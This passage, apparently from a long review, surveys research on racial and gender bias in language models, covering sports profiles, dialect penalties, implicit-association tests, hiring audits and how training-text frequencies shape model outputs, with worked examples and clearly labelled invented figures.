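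*Probing Gender Bias in Multilingual LLMs* (2025) found a similar association with gymnastics in both Persian and English. Models linked gymnastics and figure skating with women, but almost never football, basketball, wrestling or boxing. The two studies agree less on other sports. Basketball, for example, was nearly balanced in the Olympic answers, at 0.05. The studies seem to measure different things, namely whose results a model retrieves and whom it imagines playing a sport.

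Neither study tested whether models credit male and female athletes with different qualities, such as power for men and grace for women. The Olympic results are closest to Entman's idea of framing as selection, because the models left out facts they could have given.

### Where models already write about athletes

ESPN and Major League Soccer have used automated match reports, and language models have become part of preparation for the NFL draft. A draft profile leaves more room for bias than a short match report because it consists largely of descriptors of the player, while the report mostly covers who scored and when.

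Research on such systems has grown quickly. *A Survey of Large Models in Sports* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) covers 241 papers from January 2020 to July 2025, on 19 tasks that include match reports, live commentary and talent scouting. Recent scouting systems use retrieval, in which a program searches a collection of documents and gives the most relevant ones to the language model. Researchers have used this to speed up searches for football players.

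Retrieval could pass on a framing bias before the model writes anything. A club that searches for "an intelligent midfielder" will tend to find players whose past reports use words like "intelligent". If scouts have used such words less often for Black players, a Black midfielder who plays the same way may not appear in the results.

Computer vision is a separate technology from language models, although clubs may use both in one product. A vision system can follow players on video, recognise a pass or tackle, or measure how fast someone ran. It can make mistakes, and the mistakes could differ between groups. But the choice of what to praise comes later, when a language model receives a measured speed of 34 km/h along with 20 other figures and selects which to mention.

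Xu and colleagues report that developers usually evaluate systems that generate video commentary using scores such as CIDEr and ROUGE-L, which compare the generated words with reference text. When the reference is human commentary, these scores can't reveal framing bias, and may slightly favor a system that reproduces the commentators' habits over one that avoids them.

### How to test it directly

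A direct test would start with matched players in a single position, much as Merullo and colleagues proposed for real quarterbacks. Each fact sheet would give an invented quarterback's statistics, height, weight, sprint time and experience, under both Black-associated and white-associated names. Because every player has the same position, it couldn't explain a difference in the descriptors. The researcher could then repeat the test for receivers or defenders. The researcher could also ask the model to suggest a position for a player whose sheet doesn't give one, because assigning positions by race would be a separate bias.

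The model would also need source reports like the ones scouts write, and the researcher should vary these separately from the names. Each quarterback would have one report that mainly praises his judgement and another that mainly praises his speed. Suppose the model then mentioned judgement in the following shares of its profiles (the figures are invented):

| Name on the profile | Source praises judgement | Source praises speed |
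|---|---|---|
| White-associated | 80% | 30% |
| Black-associated | 72% | 22% |

Changing the name changes the result by 8 points, and changing the source report changes it by 50. Suppose that real scouts praise judgement in 60% of their reports on white quarterbacks and 40% of those on Black quarterbacks. In ordinary use, the model would then mention judgement in 60% of profiles of white players (0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 30) and 42% of profiles of Black players (0.4 × 72 + 0.6 × 22). Of that 18-point gap, 10 points would come from the scouts' reports and 8 from the model's response to the name.

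A study that used only real reports under real names would find a 20-point gap in the reports and an 18-point gap in the profiles, which would suggest that the model had slightly reduced the scouts' bias and added none of its own. A study that varied only names would find an 8-point gap and miss the other 10 points that a club would see. Anyone trying to fix the problem needs both figures, because better source reports would remove only those 10 points.

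Comparing each profile with the report behind it would show how the bias arises. The researcher can count how many mental and physical descriptors the model keeps from each report. Given four of each, it might keep three mental and two physical descriptors under a white-associated name, but two mental and three physical under a Black-associated name. The researcher also needs to count descriptors the model invents separately, since inventing a compliment is a different fault from omitting one. Mental and physical descriptors need separate totals too, because a model might praise Black players' speed more often without praising their judgement less.

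Removing the name might not hide a player's race. According to *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), earlier research on nine models found that the prose of anonymised CVs still revealed applicants' demographic identity. Scouting reports may do the same through a home town, a college or the scout's wording. The researcher should therefore write the reports from scratch or check whether a model can guess race from them. Some profiles should also state the player's race or include a photograph, since Tonneau and colleagues found that different cues to race can lead to different conclusions.

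If the test also asks for a draft order, the researcher has to rotate the order in which the athletes are listed. Vohra and Ravikiran found that being listed first raised a candidate's rank by 0.11 places, an effect at least comparable to any they found for race. Some of their requests showed the same application under four names, but others mixed candidates of different quality to disguise the test. When they asked models directly what the mixed requests were for, only 2% of the answers mentioned a test of fairness or bias.

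The sample would have to be fairly large. If about half of all profiles mention judgement, an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point gap requires

n = 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.05² ≈ 1,570

independent profiles per group. With 20 profiles per name and a correlation of 0.05 between them, the design effect raises this to about 3,060 profiles under some 150 names. Using the same fact sheets for both groups should bring the number down somewhat. Generating that many short profiles is cheap, and most of the work would go into writing realistic scouting reports and checking the coding of the descriptors by hand.

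## Do biased associations change scores and decisions?

A slanted scouting report does a player the most harm if it also lowers his draft position or his pay. Researchers have mostly studied whether biased associations affect decisions outside sport, in hiring, pay and criminal justice. The results depend heavily on which cue signals a person's group and on what the model has to decide. Nearly every model tested rates people lower when they write in African American English. Models also tend to follow stereotypes when they have to divide two roles between two people. A name on an ordinary job application usually has a much smaller effect, and in many newer models that effect favours minority candidates.

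### The same message in two dialects

A model has an overt bias if it gives biased answers when asked about a group directly, and a covert bias if the group affects its answers only through indirect cues or choices. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) separated the two in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* by studying African American English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar.

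Hofmann and colleagues adapted a method from sociolinguistics in which listeners hear recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers. They replaced the recordings with tweets. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its standard American version begins "I am so happy". The researchers put each tweet into a sentence such as "a person who says this tends to be" and measured how likely the model was to continue with each adjective on a list. Because the two versions mean the same thing and neither mentions race, only the dialect could explain a difference. They got similar results with unpaired tweets, which are more realistic but differ in topic.

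The adjectives came from a series of surveys about Americans' stereotypes, which Bergsieker and colleagues continued in 2012. For GPT-2 and two other early models, the five adjectives most strongly linked to African American English included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". Those three were also among the top five that Americans chose for African Americans in 1933 and 1951. When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 about African Americans directly, the models produced only positive adjectives, such as "brilliant".

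The researchers also compared GPT-3 with its successor, GPT-3.5, whose post-training included human feedback (people's judgements of its answers). The table gives the average favourability of the adjectives, from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive).

| Model | Asked about African Americans | Judging from dialect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, without human feedback | 0.22 | −1.15 |
| GPT-3.5, with human feedback | 1.05 | −1.03 |

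The overt stereotypes became much more favourable, while the covert ones changed by no more than chance could explain. Larger models also had less overt bias but more covert bias than smaller ones.

Dialect also affected decisions. The models linked African American English most strongly with jobs such as cook, soldier and guard, and least strongly with psychologist, professor and economist. In an imaginary trial where a text by the defendant was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of the time when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. In a second trial, the researchers told the models that the defendant had committed first-degree murder and made them choose between life imprisonment and death. They chose death 27.7% of the time for African American English and 22.8% for standard English.

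A real court would have evidence about the crime, so these gaps don't predict how often a model would convict the wrong person. They show that dialect alone can change which of two options a model chooses. Hofmann and colleagues also tested Appalachian English and text with added errors, and concluded that a general penalty for non-standard writing couldn't explain their results.

### Dialect in newer models

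GPT-4 was the newest model in that study, but later models have the same problem. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) tested 19 models in early 2026, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. He used them as annotators, which label texts for researchers or companies (as angry or polite, for example). For the dialect experiment, he prepared 15 self-introductions and 20 messages, each in both dialects, and had the models answer yes-or-no questions about them.

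All 19 models rated the writers of African American English as less professional, less educated and less hireable. On average, the share of "yes" answers was 77 percentage points lower for a professional tone, 69 for an educated speaker and 31 for hireability. It was also 18 points lower for intelligence and 15 for self-discipline, though not every model showed these two gaps.

The gaps in ratings of intelligence and discipline are better evidence of prejudice than the larger gaps in ratings of "professional tone." Professional tone is partly a matter of convention, and many human annotators would probably also label any informal text unprofessional. But nothing in the grammar of a self-introduction indicates that its writer is less intelligent or less disciplined. Törnberg also built the dialect versions by applying a list of features systematically, and Hofmann and colleagues had found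 that texts with more of these features produce stronger stereotypes, so people who use only a few of them might face smaller penalties.

*Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) used real conversations between people and chatbots instead of constructed dialect. It placed each conversation before a new question, such as what starting salary to ask for given a particular job, education and experience. Llama 3 and Qwen 3 recommended lower salaries to non-white users than to white users, and higher salaries to women than to men. The average differences were at most several hundred dollars. The conversations also differed in subject, so a model may have been responding to what people talked about as well as how they wrote. Even so, the result for women goes against the usual stereotype and against the idea that covert associations always lower the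 ratings of disadvantaged groups.

### Word associations and choices between two people

Psychologists often measure covert bias in people with the Implicit Association Test. Participants sort words or faces by pressing one of two keys, and they usually respond faster when one key combines a group with a matching stereotype, such as men with careers. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, adapted this idea to chatbots. Their word association test gives a model two names, such as Julia and Ben, and a shuffled list of words, half about home and half about work. The model has to write one of the names after each word. The score is

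bias = (share of Julia's words that concern home) + (share of Ben's words that concern work) − 1

A score of 1 means the model followed the stereotype every time, and a score near 0 means it showed no pattern. In one answer, GPT-4 assigned seven school subjects to "girl", five of them in the arts and humanities, and seven to "boy", five of them in science or mathematics, which gives a score of 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. In another answer, it matched all eight pleasant words with "white" and all eight unpleasant words with "black", for a score of 1.

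Bai and colleagues ran the test on eight models and found a bias for 19 of 21 stereotypes. The models included GPT-4, even though it had answered 98% of BBQ's ambiguous questions correctly. However, the word association test gives a model almost nothing to go on except the stereotype. A person who knew the stereotype and rejected it might still sort the words that way, assuming that was the point of the puzzle.

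The researchers therefore added a relative decision test. In one version, GPT-4 wrote short profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, then suggested which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. It tended to give weddings to Julia and management to Ben. In a hiring test, it more often recommended the Black candidate for a secretarial job and the white candidate for an executive one. Across the eight models, the bias in decisions was weaker than the bias in word associations, but it again appeared for 19 of the 21 stereotypes.

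Bai and colleagues had GPT-4 do both tasks in a single prompt to test whether the associations predict the decisions. An increase of 1 in the association score multiplied the odds of a stereotyped decision by 2.68. If a model with a score of 0 made such a decision half the time, a model with a score of 1 would make it about 73% of the time.

This is weaker evidence of cause than it may seem. GPT-4 made the decision right after matching names with words, so it may have been staying consistent with its earlier answer. It also wrote the two profiles itself. If it described Julia as warm and Ben as ambitious, it could have based the workshop assignments on those descriptions, which would be a direct example of framing bias affecting a decision. An experiment could check this by having the model choose between profiles written by someone else, with the names swapped.

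The format of the decision also mattered, because judging people separately removed GPT-4's bias in who received favourable roles but not in who received unfavourable ones. When GPT-4 considered one person at a time and answered yes or no, it approved 97% of favourable assignments for members of marginalised groups and 93% for other people. For example, a female student could study science because no male student was competing for the place. But GPT-4 approved unfavourable assignments for 85% of people from marginalised groups and only 59% of others.

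Forced choices reveal small preferences because the model must pick one person for each role. Suppose a model rates Ben 7.1 and Julia 7.0 for a management workshop. A company that accepts everyone above 6 will take both, but a company that wants only one leader will always take Ben. Many decisions at work are like the second case, such as choosing a starting quarterback.

Newer models still make stereotyped associations. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) repeated the word association test for the 15 stereotypes that had shown consistent bias. Without extended reasoning, GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 had average scores between 0.41 and 0.59. With reasoning, Claude's average fell to 0.18, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 0.13, but the averages for Gemini and Llama hardly changed.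 In *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, Jia, Wen and colleagues (2026) found no significant benefit from reasoning across ten models. Stronger associations also predicted discriminatory choices in medical decisions in their tests, which extends the link beyond GPT-4.

### A test of effort rather than decisions

Lee and Lai (2025), in *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, adapted the Implicit Association Test differently, measuring how much text a model produced while reasoning instead of how long a person takes to press a key. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the research in November 2026, but the figures here come from the preprint.

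Each prompt listed the names and words in every category and then gave a rule. One rule told the model to classify men's names as "career" and women's names as "family", and the other reversed the pairing. The model then received a single name, such as Steve. Each rule determined the correct answer, so any extra reasoning under the reversed rule would suggest that the unfamiliar pairing took more work. In the paper's illustration, classifying Steve took 64 reasoning tokens under the stereotyped rule and 192 under the reversed one.

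OpenAI's o3-mini used on average 53% more reasoning tokens when the pairing went against the usual association, and the difference was significant in nine of ten tests. DeepSeek-R1 and two smaller open models showed broadly the same pattern. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did the opposite in the race and gender tests, reasoning for longer when the pairing matched the stereotype. It often recognised the task as an Implicit Association Test, and the abbreviation "IAT" appeared 1,672 times in its reasoning.

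All five models, including Claude, also reasoned for longer when the rule matched flowers with unpleasant words and insects with pleasant ones. The measure therefore detects any unfamiliar pairing, whether or not it reflects prejudice. Longer reasoning is also weak evidence of whether a model would treat Steve unfairly, because the model can still answer correctly.

The models sometimes refused the task, which is closer to making a decision. Almost all refusals came in the tests of race, where each rule linked one group's names with unpleasant words and the other's with pleasant ones. The rule that linked white-associated names with unpleasant words drew 85% of o3-mini's refusals, while the rule that linked Black-associated names with unpleasant words drew 84% of Claude's. Lee and Lai interpret o3-mini's refusals as resistance to text that contradicts stereotypes. It is also possible that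 o3-mini more readily treated insults to white people as offensive, while Claude did so for insults to Black people.

### When the job advertisement changes the score

Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, varied both the candidate and the language of the job advertisement, whereas most hiring audits vary only the candidate. They wrote 20 advertisements with agentic words such as "competitive" and "decisive", and 20 with communal words such as "collaborative" and "supportive". Six small open models then rated from 1 to 10 how strongly they would recommend each job to a man or a woman with identical qualifications.

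Women averaged 6.72 for the agentic advertisements and 7.53 for the communal ones, while men averaged 6.85 and 7.11. Kitahara and Yamaguchi describe women's lower score for the agentic advertisements as a penalty, because the difference between the two kinds of advertisement was statistically significant for women but not for men. But women scored only 0.13 points below men for the agentic jobs and 0.42 points above them for the communal jobs, so on these figures the models marked women up for communal work more than they marked them down for agentic work. The significance tests also compared the advertisements separately for each gender, which doesn't establish that the effect of the wording differed between women and men.

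The jobs differed as well as the wording. Agentic advertisements were for posts such as regional director, and communal ones were for posts such as patient care coordinator. To separate the two effects, the researchers showed the models only the title or only the description. The gap for women remained with the description alone (0.69 points) but was not significant with the title alone. This suggests that the wording accounted for most of the effect, although the descriptions still gave some idea of the work.

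In the experiment on race, the job titles stayed the same. One version of each advertisement used inclusive language, such as a welcome to candidates from underrepresented backgrounds, and the other used phrases such as "seamless cultural fit", which can be a coded way to exclude people.

| Candidate | Inclusive advertisement | "Cultural fit" advertisement | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 7.16 | 6.16 | −1.00 |
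| Black | 8.45 | 6.25 | −2.20 |
| Asian American | 8.26 | 6.69 | −1.57 |
| Hispanic | 8.38 | 6.41 | −1.97 |

In Kitahara and Yamaguchi's study, white candidates had the lowest average score whether the advertisement used inclusive or "cultural fit" language. The paper emphasises that "cultural fit" language lowered the scores of non-white candidates the most, but these larger falls mainly removed a large advantage that those candidates had under inclusive language.

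The researchers call that advantage "prosocial overcorrection", a reversal of bias that favours the formerly disfavoured group on identical facts. The term fits the scores, but the models may also have been following the advertisement, since an employer who welcomes underrepresented candidates gives a reason to recommend the job to them. The prompts also stated each candidate's race outright, which real applications often don't. The largest model tested had 8 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to larger ones.

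### A hiring game with invented groups

A model can make biased decisions without having learned a biased association from its training text. *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) showed that models can form stereotypes about groups that don't exist.

In the game, the model plays a hiring consultant in a fictional town whose residents come from four villages, Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. It fills 40 jobs one at a time, choosing among one applicant from each village. The jobs range from lawyer and doctor to childcare aide and janitor. After each choice, the model is told whether the person was a good fit. In the main version, everyone has a 90% chance of success in every job, regardless of village.

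The models nevertheless began to assign people from different villages to different jobs. If the first Tufa lawyer succeeded, the model tended to choose Tufa applicants for similar jobs and rarely tried anyone else. With a 90% success rate, nearly every early choice seemed correct. The models sorted people more strongly than human players did, and newer and larger models did so more than older and smaller ones.

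Wu and colleagues measured the sorting with a stratification index:

SI = log₂ 4 − average H(p_g)

Here p_g is the distribution of group g's jobs over four categories, and H is its entropy, which measures how evenly the jobs are spread. A group with its jobs spread equally over all four categories has an entropy of 2 and adds nothing to the index. The index would be 2 if every group worked in only one category, and 1 if every group split its jobs equally between two. Chance alone produces a value somewhat above zero, because each group gets only about ten jobs. Five recent models averaged 1.13 in a variant of the game about placing refugees and 1.26 in one about assigning conscripts.

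More experience didn't correct the mistakes. In another version, each village really was best at one kind of job, with success rates between 75% and 90%. After 40 rounds, the models named the best village for a job 26.3% of the time, barely above the 25% they would get by guessing, and doubling the number of rounds didn't help. Details about the applicants helped more. In the refugee version, giving each person's age and education lowered the index by an average of 0.70.

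The researchers also tried the game with Black, white, Hispanic and Asian applicants and with jobs stereotypically associated with each group. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash again sorted people strongly, with indices from 1.21 to 1.52. Which group ended up in which jobs varied much less between runs than it had with unfamiliar groups, which suggests that the models relied on associations they already had. If a club lets a model learn from its past signings, the model might start with an inherited belief about who plays which position and might form another from the first few players who succeed.

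Wu and colleagues tested several changes to the instructions. One added the sentence "Try to be fair in your decisions." Another offered a diversity bonus on top of the point for each successful hire:

bonus = 1 / (1 + earlier hires from the same village in that kind of job)

Suppose there are ten vacancies for one kind of job. Hiring only Tufa applicants earns a bonus of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10, or about 2.9 points. Spreading the jobs as evenly as possible over the four villages earns about 6.7. The expected number of successful hires is nine in both cases, so spreading the jobs is clearly better.

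The bonus worked far better than the instruction to be fair. With it, every model except Gemini, which remained biased, sorted people less than random choice would, and less than human players who had the same bonus. The instruction and general statements about equality or the town's values sometimes reduced the sorting, but by much less. One likely reason is that "fair" doesn't specify what a model should change. A model that picks the village with the best record so far may already fit one meaning of fairness.

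The villages were also equally good at everything, so spreading the jobs among them didn't reduce the number of successful hires. Real employers won't always have that advantage. When the researchers secretly made each village suited to a different kind of work, the bonus lowered the number of successful hires. Real groups can differ in their success rates because of schooling or experience, and an employer would usually do better to measure those directly.

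### How models can favour a group and still stereotype it

In his annotation study, Törnberg found both results in the same models. Besides running the dialect experiment, he inserted names associated with different groups into 211 short biographies and had the models answer 39 yes-or-no questions about each person. All 19 models rated people with Black-associated names as more hireable than people with white-associated names, by an average of 3.1 percentage points. The average advantage for Arab names was 7.6 points.

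But 18 of the 19 models also rated people with Black-associated names as less self-disciplined, by an average of 6 points, and as less warm and more aggressive. Asian-associated names raised intelligence ratings by 4.3 points and lowered leadership ratings by 3.2. The self-discipline gap resembles the old claim in sports commentary that white players work harder.

Most of the gaps for names are small. Of 2,964 comparisons, one for each combination of model, question and group, only 116 were statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The evidence of widespread stereotyping is therefore mainly how often different models showed gaps in the same direction. That agreement is informative, but all the models read the same biographies and names, so an oddity in those materials could have affected all of them.

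Other audits have found similar preferences. In the hiring test by Gao and colleagues, most models released after 2023 slightly favoured Black-associated names, whereas the older models in Haim and colleagues' audit mostly gave less favourable advice about people with such names. Kitahara and Yamaguchi describe an audit by An and colleagues that used more than 360,000 randomised CVs. Leading models gave lower scores to Black men but higher scores to Black women, so averaging over all Black candidates would have hidden much of both effects.

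A model can favour a group in hiring and still stereotype its members, because its answers about hiring don't have to follow from its answers about a person's qualities. Törnberg suggests that developers have trained models against discrimination by name in hiring, which outsiders can easily test, but have left other judgements largely alone. Suppose a name associated with a group lowers a model's estimate of self-discipline by 6 points, and self-discipline counts for half of the hiring score. The name would then lower the hiring score by 3 points. If post-training adds 6 points to the hiring score for people in that group, they end up 3 points ahead. The model would still rate them as less disciplined, and could include that in a reference or use it to decide who should lead a project.

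This explanation also fits the difference between names and dialect. The same models that raised hireability by 3 points for a Black-associated name lowered it by 31 points for African American English. Training on examples with names wouldn't necessarily affect how a model responds to grammar. But Törnberg tested only finished models, so he couldn't observe whether post-training caused the reversal. The texts also differed, since the names appeared in biographies and the dialect in messages written by the person being judged.

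Two further studies suggest that equal hiring rates can hide differences in how a model reaches its decisions. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) identified internal signals of expertise in Gemma and Llama models and showed that strengthening or weakening them changed how often the models hired. Hiring rates did not differ significantly between demographic groups, but the strength of the signals did. Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, used profiles from the freelance marketplace Malt and found minimal average discrimination against minority groups, but evidence of productivity carried different weight for different groups. If a strong portfolio adds 2 points and a weak one subtracts 2 in one group, but each changes the score by only 1 point in another, the groups' averages can be equal even though strong candidates in the second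 group score lower than equally strong candidates in the first.

Even a small bias can have large effects if many employers use similar models. If ten companies each reject half of all applicants independently, about one applicant in 1,000 is rejected by all ten, but if the companies all make the same decisions, half of applicants are rejected everywhere. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) compared models from ten providers and found that their hiring biases were correlated, with rates of systemic exclusion ranging from 12.2% to 21.7% across demographic groups. Human reviewers may not correct much of the bias. Kitahara and Yamaguchi describe an experiment with 528 people, who followed a moderately biased system's recommendations up to 90% of the time.

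## How does a pattern in training text become a pattern in a model?

In pretraining, a model does best when the probability it gives each word matches how often that word occurs in the same context in the training text. If writers call white quarterbacks smart more often than Black ones, a model that predicts the text well will do the same. This argument is solid for passages like those in the training text but weaker for people the model has never read about, who are usually the subjects of references and scouting reports.

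### What next-word training rewards

Let s be the words so far and w the word that actually comes next. The model assigns a probability p(w | s) to that word, and training lowers the average, over the whole text, of

loss = −log p(w | s)

The loss is close to 0 when the model gives the right word a probability near 1, and large when it gives that word a very low probability.

Suppose "smart" follows a certain phrase 6% of the time, and the model gives it probability q. The average loss for predicting whether "smart" comes next is −[0.06 log q + 0.94 log(1 − q)]. This is lowest where 0.06/q = 0.94/(1 − q), which gives q = 0.06. The loss there is 0.227 (using natural logarithms). It rises to 0.239 at q = 0.03 and to 0.247 at q = 0.12, so understating the pattern and exaggerating it both increase the loss.

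*A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (Saunshi, Malladi and Arora, 2020) states the general result that the average loss equals a constant plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities are from the text's. The divergence is zero only when the two match, so the loss is lowest only when the model's probabilities equal the conditional frequencies of the text. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) points out that training on example answers uses the same loss, which pulls the model towards the frequencies in those answers. The argument doesn't extend to training on preferences or rewards, which has different objectives.

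The result holds whether or not the training text is fair or accurate. It applies only to contexts that occur in that text, and Saunshi and colleagues note that real models can't reach the minimum loss because their data, training and capacity are limited. A fact sheet about an invented quarterback is almost certainly a new context, so the model has to extrapolate from passages that resemble it, and the loss alone doesn't determine how it does this.

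### Recalling a person and guessing from a group

A model can repeat what people wrote about a famous quarterback. If journalists spent 15 years calling him cerebral, "cerebral" is a good prediction after his name, whatever his race. This recall can also affect how the model describes other people who share his name. In *You are grounded!*, Shwartz, Rudinger and Tafjord (2020) found that early models completed "Donald is a" very differently from the same phrase with other names, and often more negatively than average. They also found that changing a name could change a model's answers to reading comprehension questions.

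For a person the model knows little about, it can use group inference instead. Suppose "smart" makes up 6% of the descriptors for white quarterbacks in the training text and 3% of those for Black quarterbacks. (These figures are invented, and for simplicity every quarterback is one or the other.) If a name affects the prediction only through the race it suggests, then

P(smart | name) = P(white | name) × 6% + P(Black | name) × 3%

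A name that suggests an 80% chance of being white gives 0.8 × 6% + 0.2 × 3% = 5.4%. A name that suggests a 20% chance gives 0.2 × 6% + 0.8 × 3% = 3.6%. The model doesn't have to label anyone's race to behave this way, since any predictor that matched the frequencies would produce these numbers.

The gap between the two names is 1.8 points, compared with 3 points in the text, because neither name identifies a person's race with certainty. A name-swap test can therefore show a smaller gap than the one in the text, even if the model has learned the text's pattern perfectly.

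Facts about the player may shrink the gap further, but only to the extent that they explain why writers used the word more for one group than the other. Suppose "smart" makes up 10% of the descriptors for quarterbacks known for studying film, whether they are white or Black. Once a fact sheet mentions film study, the best prediction is 10% for either name. But if the figures for film-studying quarterbacks are 12% for white players and 8% for Black ones, the best predictions for the same two names are 11.2% and 8.8%.

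Models can infer race from names, as this route requires. Dasanaike (2026), in *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*, gave six models the names and counties of 10,000 voters each from Florida and North Carolina, with equal numbers of white, Black, Hispanic and Asian voters. Gemini 3 Flash correctly identified voters' self-reported race about 84% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Removing the county made little difference to its accuracy. GPT-4.1-mini recognised 91% of white voters in Florida but only 49% of Black voters, so a name-swap test could easily understate its racial bias.

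Gender is easier to infer from a name than race is. In *Demographic Inference from Social Media Data with Multimodal Foundation Models* (2025), GPT models given only user names correctly judged gender for 94% of 263 profiles on X and race for 69%. This may partly explain why name-based tests have found more consistent differences by gender than by race.

A name isn't essential either. *Beyond the Name* (2026) removed identifying details from résumés and kept the listed languages the same, and models still recovered the person's ethnic or cultural group 76% of the time. With the faintest cues, the rate ranged from 9% to 69% depending on the model.

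A model that can infer someone's group doesn't necessarily use that inference when describing them. The best evidence that models can perform differently at recall and inference is a test by Berman and colleagues, described in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026). The researchers asked eleven models to identify the speaker of a quotation, and balanced the speakers by fame, race and gender. Accuracy differed between groups mainly when the models had to work from indirect evidence, not when they could recall the speaker. Similarly, in Biester's Olympic study, models recalled the women's medallists as well as the men's but favoured the men when the question was ambiguous. Neither test counted the descriptors that models used for people.

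### Encyclopaedia entries and web pages

Sports commentary is only a small part of a model's training text, so it matters whether other kinds of text also describe groups differently. Wikipedia is a good source to check because it is commonly used as training data and contains hundreds of thousands of biographies.

In *Controlled Analyses of Social Biases in Wikipedia Bios*, Field, Park and colleagues (2021) collected 444,045 English articles about living people. They paired each article about a woman with the most similar article about a man, judging similarity by Wikipedia's category labels. Rare labels such as "American short story writers" counted for more than common ones such as "Living people". Before matching, the words most typical of men's articles included "season", "League" and "club", because more of the men were athletes. After matching, words such as "himself" and "wife" replaced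 them.

Matching also removed an apparent sign that editors favoured African Americans. Their articles averaged 902 words, against 711 for the whole comparison group, but against matched articles the averages were 943 and 959, a difference that chance could explain. A gap remained for women, whose articles averaged 669 words across 64,828 matched pairs, against 792 for men's. Topics differed too. "Personal Life" sections took up 8.5% of articles about non-binary people and 2.7% of their matches. These are differences in length and topic rather than in descriptors, but they affect which facts about a person a model is trained on.

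The study's comparison by race doesn't cover quarterbacks, because Field and colleagues left out football and basketball players, whose articles so often gave no racial category. More generally, editors often label minorities and rarely label white people, a pattern sociologists call markedness. For example, Barack Obama's article was in the category "African American United States senators", while George W. Bush's was in "Governors of Texas", with no mention of race.

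Markedness probably explains why white people had the largest share of negative sentences of any racial or ethnic group in a study of Common Crawl, the collection of web pages that developers use most widely for pretraining. Udagawa, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification*, sampled more than 3 million English documents from it and searched for 97 words that name groups. One classifier discarded irrelevant uses, keeping "Asian visitors" but not "Asian cuisine". A second labeled each remaining sentence as showing positive, neutral or negative regard for the group, and it labeled over 20% of the sentences about white people negative.

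Web writers probably don't hold white people in especially low regard. The words most strongly tied to negative sentences about them included "supremacist" and "racists", which suggests that people tend to write "white" when racism is the subject. Most sentences about white people don't mention their race, so the search would have missed them. A model could therefore learn unflattering associations with the word "white" and flattering ones with names such as Greg, and a test that states race could produce different results from one that uses names.

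The same analysis found familiar stereotypes. Negative sentences about Arabs typically included the word "terrorist", and positive ones "generosity" and "hospitality". But regard measures tone towards a whole group, and the classifier was trained on another language model's labels, which may be biased. The analysis doesn't show whether web writers attribute different qualities to individual Arabs and Europeans when the facts are the same.

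### Reference letters that people wrote

Reference letters are more relevant to the question because they are written to credit a person with qualities. Most are confidential, so few are likely to be in any model's training text. They are evidence of how people write such descriptions rather than a direct source of the patterns in models' descriptions.

In an early study, Trix and Psenka looked at recommendation letters for applicants to medical faculties. According to *Can AI Mitigate Bias in Writing Letters of Recommendation?*, the nouns "accomplishment" and "achievement" appeared in 13% of the letters for men and 3% of those for women.

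In the most thorough study, *Gender Differences in Reference Letters* (2023), Eberhardt, Facchini and Rueda analysed 11,846 letters for 3,721 economists who applied for junior posts at a British university between 2017 and 2021. They concentrated on the end of each letter, where the writer sums up the candidate, and counted words from several lists. "Ability" words included "talent" and "creative", while "grindstone" words included "hardworking" and "diligent". The 195 academic economists they asked to sort samples of the words broadly agreed with the lists.

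Letters for women contained more grindstone words than letters for men, by 0.05 to 0.12 standard deviations depending on the sample and the adjustments. They also contained slightly fewer ability words, but chance could explain that difference in the main analysis. The grindstone result held after adjusting for the candidate's field, publications and university. Differences also remained between letters the same writer wrote for men and for women, so they did not arise simply because women had different referees.

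The effect is small for any one letter. If the scores followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.06 standard deviations would mean that a random woman's letter had more grindstone language than a random man's about 52% of the time. A model that matched such text exactly would learn an equally small tendency. Effort is the lesser compliment in these letters, whereas in the sports stereotype white players get credit for both effort and intelligence. A single association between effort and low status wouldn't produce both patterns.

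Not every study finds a clear difference. In *Linguistic Analysis of Racial and Gender Biases in Letters of Recommendation*, a study of 431 letters for would-be neurologists, the main analysis found no significant differences by gender, although letters by full professors contained more gendered language when they were about men. *Out of the Lab and Into the World* reports that profiles of scientists in *The New York Times* and *The Scientist* used more agentic than communal words for both women and men. Both studies had far smaller samples than the economists did, so they could easily have missed a difference of 0.06 standard deviations. Still, their results are a reason not to assume that every kind of text has the same slant.

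### From the Dolma corpus to the OLMo models

Researchers can compare a model with its training text only if they have access to both. Most developers keep their data private, but the Allen Institute for AI released its OLMo models together with Dolma, the collection of about three trillion tokens used to pretrain them. *How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) used OLMo and Dolma to study how often women appear in connection with 220 occupations.

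For each occupation, researchers retrieved 100,000 documents from Dolma and split them into sentences. They then counted how often gendered words such as "she" or "brother" appeared in sentences that mentioned the job. Only 28 of the 220 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones. "Homemaker" had the highest female share, at 84.8%.

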